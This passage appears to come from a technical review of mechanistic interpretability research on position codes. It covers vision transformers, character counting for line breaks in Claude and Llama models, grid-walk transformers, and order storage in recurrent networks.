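The models differ in training as well as position encoding, which limits comparison between the two groups. Only one pair in the study by Mannes and colleagues shares a training recipe, and both models in it classify about 84.6% of images correctly. With shuffled patches, the model with learned position vectors has an SSDC of 0.57 before the first layer, and the rotary model has 0.03. The training recipe therefore does not explain the difference in where position first appears.

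In later layers, training seems to matter at least as much as the encoding. Position is almost perfectly decodable at layer 2 in all four models with learned vectors. By layer 11, exact-position accuracy is 8% in the label-trained model, 35% in AugReg, 69% in the self-supervised model DINO and 91% in the sharpness-aware one.

Pawlowsky and colleagues found a similar spread when they used linear probes to predict patch coordinates from the final activations of published models. They used microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom. R² is the share of variance in the coordinates that a probe explained.

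| Model | Encoding | Training | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | RoPE | No labels | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 (small) | Learned | No labels | 0.86 |
| Masked autoencoder | Learned | Reconstruct hidden patches | 0.79 |
| Segment Anything | Learned | Outline objects | 0.77 |
| DINO (small) | Learned | No labels | 0.66 |
| DeiT | Learned | Category labels | 0.21 |
| CLIP | Learned | Match images to captions | 0.12 |
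| EVA02 | RoPE | Supervised | 0.09 |
| Original vision transformer | Learned | Category labels | 0.07 |

The probe was fitted on only about 2.5% of an image's patches and had to predict the coordinates of the others, so it couldn't succeed by assigning numbers to unrelated vectors. In DINOv2, some single output channels varied almost linearly across the image regardless of its content, so each represented position along one direction.

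The geometry of DINOv2 is consistent with this. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found that its position code uses many dimensions in early layers, where a probe can identify the exact patch, and shrinks to a plane in the last layers. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content by averaging over images, much as Song and Zhong did for texts. In DINOv2, the position part remains a two-dimensional sheet throughout, while in a model trained on labels it collapses towards a line by layer 5. Some attention components in both models compare position with position, but most of the interaction involves content.

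The training task may explain part of the difference. According to Fel and colleagues, DINOv2 learns partly by predicting hidden patches, with a softmax over about 128,000 learned prototypes. The log-odds formula applies to that softmax, so an output-layer explanation is possible for individual patches. Masked autoencoders and Segment Anything must also produce output for every part of an image. But the original DINO, which learns by matching summaries of whole images, also retains position, as does the sharpness-aware classifier.

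The rotary models only partly fit the attention-use explanation, which predicts that they store less position information. At layer 4, exact-position accuracy was 16% to 32% in the four rotary models and 90% to 100% in the four with learned vectors. But DINOv3 has the most linear position code in the last layer of any model in the table, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found that this code grows stronger with depth. No experiment has tested whether DINOv3's attention heads use it. The code could be a by-product of border effects that accumulate from layer to layer. Probing an untrained rotary model would help show how much of the signal arises without learning.

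## Two comparisons: counting characters in a line, and recurrent networks

Two further cases help separate the possible reasons for a linear position code. The number of characters in a line of text clearly affects the next token, and recurrent networks work without attention.

### Predicting a line break

Emails, source code and court rulings often wrap at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to work out whether the next word fits on the line. It receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it must add up the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

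*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line. Anthropic's researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, the number of characters since the last line break, although the model's representation of the count is curved. The researchers averaged the layer-2 activations of all tokens with the same count and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages trace a curve that resembles a helix, and the curve twists further in the other three. The similarity between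 two averages falls as their counts move apart, becomes negative and then rises again, much as it does for GPT-2's position vectors.

The code is also less precise for long lines. The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Classifiers trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

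Two interventions show that the model uses this code. When the researchers removed its main dimensions from one early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt in which the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit, and replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count. Making this change in only the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

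### How attention heads build the count

An idealised attention head can count the characters in a line by giving each token in the line 5% of its attention and the rest to the preceding line break, whose value vector is zero. The value vectors of all other tokens point in the same direction, and each has a length equal to the token's number of characters. After tokens of 4, 6 and 5 characters, the output has length 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. The output stays proportional to the character count until the line has 20 tokens, when no attention is left for the line break. By contrast, the counting head in a model without positional encoding produces 1/(i + 1), which is far from linear.

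Each of the heads Claude uses to count characters attends to the line break for the first few tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points, so they cover different parts of the line. Head L0H1 attends to the line break for about four tokens, while its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that, its output indicates about 40 characters, or eight tokens of average length, adjusted down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long.

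Each important head in layer 0 writes roughly along one direction, and adding their outputs produces the curve. Suppose one head's output grows from 0 to 1 over the first 20 characters, and another's grows from 0 to 1 in a perpendicular direction over the next 20. Their sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), turning a corner. With more heads whose outputs change gradually, the path becomes a smooth curve. Five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

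This count can't be a by-product of the causal mask alone, because it restarts at every line break. The heads have to learn which tokens to count from. In code diffs, the string "@@" can mark where to start counting. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, some heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next one correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

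### Comparing the count with the line width

Each line-break token also carries the width of the line it ends. Some attention heads compare this width with the current count, with the count in their queries and the width in their keys. In the residual stream, the directions that encode equal counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The query and key maps of these heads rotate the count and width curves so that they align almost perfectly. The best match for a given count is a slightly larger width, so a head attends strongly to the line break when the line is nearly full.

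A single head of this kind can't measure the remaining space. Suppose the count moves around a circle by 2.4° per character, and a head's score peaks when 5 characters remain. The score is 0.98 both when 10 characters remain and when none do. A second head whose score peaks at 15 remaining characters gives 0.98 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, so the two heads together can distinguish the two cases. Claude uses several heads with different peaks, and one of them can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. As in the search for the previous token, a code along a single direction would not work here.

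The geometry is simpler near the output. About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place with a line break above one without 91% of the time.

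This agrees with the output-layer explanation, which requires the log-odds of a line break to be linear in the final vector. But the researchers point out that the remaining count covers a much smaller range, so it may need less curvature for that reason alone. The character count is most clearly curved in the early layers, where attention heads read it.

Claude's character count, which helps to predict the next token, therefore looks much like GPT-2's token position. Both form smooth, helix-like curves in a few dimensions, although Claude's count needs six dimensions for 150 values, while three dimensions hold about 90% of the variance in GPT-2's 1,024 position vectors. Predicting the next token explains why Claude counts characters, but the comparison inside attention better explains the curve. Attention reads both codes, so comparing them can't show what shape would suit the output layer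 alone.

### The count in Llama models

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the same code in Llama-3.1-8B, a rotary model with public weights. They fitted linear probes at every layer on web text wrapped at 150 characters. The best probe, at layer 5, explained 86% of the variance in the character count, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 characters if all counts from 20 to 150 are equally common. Accuracy declined in later layers.

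Three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance in the average activations. Two rotate with the count, and the third rises almost steadily. One turn takes about 155 characters, so a 150-character line almost completes the circle, and the third component separates the line's end from its beginning. Removing these three components at layer 5 greatly increased the error in placing line breaks at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

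Todd and colleagues also measured how closely the activations of individual tokens followed an ideal helix. They then made small changes to the model's weights through two kinds of training. One used ordinary prediction errors on wrapped text. The other only moved the layer-5 activations towards the ideal helix, without using the model's output.

| Model | Variance explained by the ideal helix | Average line-break error |
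|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on prediction errors | 73% | 4.6 characters |
| Trained only on the helix | 93% | 7.3 characters |

The 69% may overstate how naturally the activations form a helix, because the probes that define its coordinates were trained to output a sine, a cosine and the count. The principal components are better evidence, because computing them does not favour a helix.

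Training on the helix alone improved the model's behaviour, which supports the view that the geometry matters. But the model with the best helix did not make the fewest errors. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. The removal test shows the model needs these dimensions, but the improvement from training must depend largely on changes elsewhere.

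Attention also compares a running count with a target in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct several random strings of equal length, and the model usually ended the next string at about the same length. They then replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model predicted an end near the length used in those other prompts, although the strings in its own prompt had 30, 40 or 50 characters.

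Three heads in layer 18 compare the current place in the string with the target length. Their queries encode the place and their keys encode the target, and both lie on curves. In two of the heads, key and query are most similar when the place equals the target, while the third head responds earlier. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the output of these heads was also high near the ends of file hashes, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. A rotary model can therefore have a curved position code that attention uses, if the task requires counting from a particular token.

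### Elapsed time in a random walk

In a simpler task, we can calculate exactly how much the output depends on position. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), researchers in Leipzig trained transformers with one or two layers on walks across a grid. In the basic version, each walk is chosen with equal probability from all 20-step paths that start and end at the origin. The model reads up to seven moves and predicts the next one. Other versions have two possible endpoints or include obstacles.

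After the first attention layer, the activations encode x/t, y/t and log t almost linearly, where x and y are the walker's coordinates and t is the number of steps taken. A linear map from these three numbers explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the activations. This is a stronger result than a successful probe because the three numbers account for most of the layer's output.

The mechanism is similar to the averaging in models without positional encoding. The head attends about equally to all moves so far. The value of each move is approximately a vector for its direction plus a vector for its position in the sequence. Averaging the direction vectors gives the displacement divided by t. Averaging the position vectors gives a vector that depends only on t, and log t fits its main component well.

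The result is weak evidence about longer sequences. Over steps 1 to 7, log t accounts for 93% of the variance in t, so a logarithmic code is hard to distinguish from a linear one.

Elapsed time does affect the next move. Let u = x + y and v = x − y, so that every move changes each of them by +1 or −1. If a move changes them by Δu and Δv, its probability in the basic version is

¼ · (1 − u·Δu / (20 − t)) · (1 − v·Δv / (20 − t)).

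At the point (2, 0), u and v are both 2, and a move to the left lowers each by 1. The probability of that move rises from 30.9% after two steps to 32.7% after six, while the probability of a move to the right falls from 19.8% to 18.4%. The pull towards the origin grows slightly stronger because the walker has less time to get back.

At the origin, u and v are zero, and each of the four moves has a probability of 25% regardless of elapsed time. The activations there still vary with elapsed time because the model uses the same weights at every point on the grid, so it computes log t even where time has no effect on the next move. OthelloGPT similarly represents squares that are not useful at the moment.

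Time is also useful in most states because the attention head supplies x/t rather than x, so later layers need t to recover the walker's location. The output therefore uses the position code in this study. The study shows that averaging in attention can produce such a code with little computation, and that the code then appears everywhere.

### Storing order by size

A recurrent network can't look back at earlier tokens, so its state vector has to hold everything it will need from them. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studies a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). For each entry of the state, a GRU computes a gate z between 0 and 1 and replaces the old value h with (1 − z)h + zu, where u is a new value computed from the token and the state.

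The task was to read one to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, the network received each token it produced as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 entries. The smallest network repeated 95% of test sequences without error, the next smallest, with 64 entries, repeated 97%, and the others repeated all of them.

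The small networks store each token's place in the sequence by the size of its vector. In a simplified model that Csordás and colleagues built, each token counts for 0.4 times as much as the one before, so the state after reading tokens a, b and c is

a + 0.4b + 0.16c.

The output layer picks the token with the largest contribution, which is a. The network then receives a as input and subtracts it, leaving 0.4b + 0.16c, so b becomes the largest. This works because each token outweighs all later ones combined. For example, a has a coefficient of 1, while 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on never exceeds 0.67. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layer to reach the next.

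A token is represented by the same direction wherever it occurs, so no direction or subspace belongs to the second position. To test whether the trained networks had a separate subspace for each position, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the state and assigned the rotated coordinates to positions. They then replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network produced the other sequence's tokens at those positions. They repeated the test with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

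The test for the onion code used one learned vector per token and a learned scale that depended on position. It replaced a token by subtracting its vector and adding the new token's vector, both multiplied by the scale for that position. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the subspace for a single position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
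| Swap the subspaces for pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change a token at the scale for its position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

When the state has 48 or 64 entries, only the onion edit works, but with 512 or more, each position has its own linear subspace. In the 64-entry network, the gates all close gradually as the sequence goes on, which shrinks later tokens. In the largest network, the gates close sharply, at different times for different entries, so each token ends up in its own part of the state.

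The onion edit also works in large networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the gates in large networks because those gates also close in order. The evidence for the onion code in small networks is that the linear edits fail in them.

### Linear codes without attention

The absence of attention doesn't fully explain the onion code, which also depends on the network's size and how it produces its output. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, but a hidden state with 48 or 64 entries has at most that many orthogonal directions. The onion code needs only 30 directions. It also requires the network to receive its own output, because the network uses that output to remove each layer.

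Csordás and colleagues tested the role of this feedback by training networks that received only blank inputs while repeating the sequence. With 128 entries, the edit for single positions succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 1% in networks with feedback. With 64 entries, the success rate of the edit for pairs rose from 1% to 95%. These networks learned linear codes although they also have no attention.

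Lee and colleagues list the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every feature as a direction. They describe the encoded feature as token position. More precisely, the GRU's final state records which token occurred at each position, whereas a transformer's position code represents the index of one token. None of Csordás and colleagues' probes predicts the index of the current token, so their experiment doesn't show how a GRU represents it.

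The result is also compatible with the output-layer explanation. The output layer needs only the next token, which it can read linearly at every step because that token has the largest contribution. Later tokens don't affect the current output, and the log-odds formula doesn't constrain how the network stores them.

The random-walk study offers a more direct comparison, since the researchers trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. The recurrent networks predicted the next move about as well as the transformers, and linear probes recovered x/t, y/t and log t from their states too. Linear decodability therefore doesn't require attention, at least over seven steps. But the three numbers explained only 48% to 79% of the variance in the recurrent networks' states, compared with 86% to 99% after attention in the transformers.

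That difference could come from something other than queries and keys. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, found that single-layer recurrent networks generalised perfectly on nearly all their counting tasks. They attribute this to recurrence, which lets a network update a count at each token, and argue that transformers have to rely on positional encodings instead. Recurrent networks also read their state through linear maps, which a GRU uses to compute its gates and new values. Removing attention therefore changes how a network counts and how much it must store in one vector, but the network is still under pressure to keep information in a form that a linear map can read.
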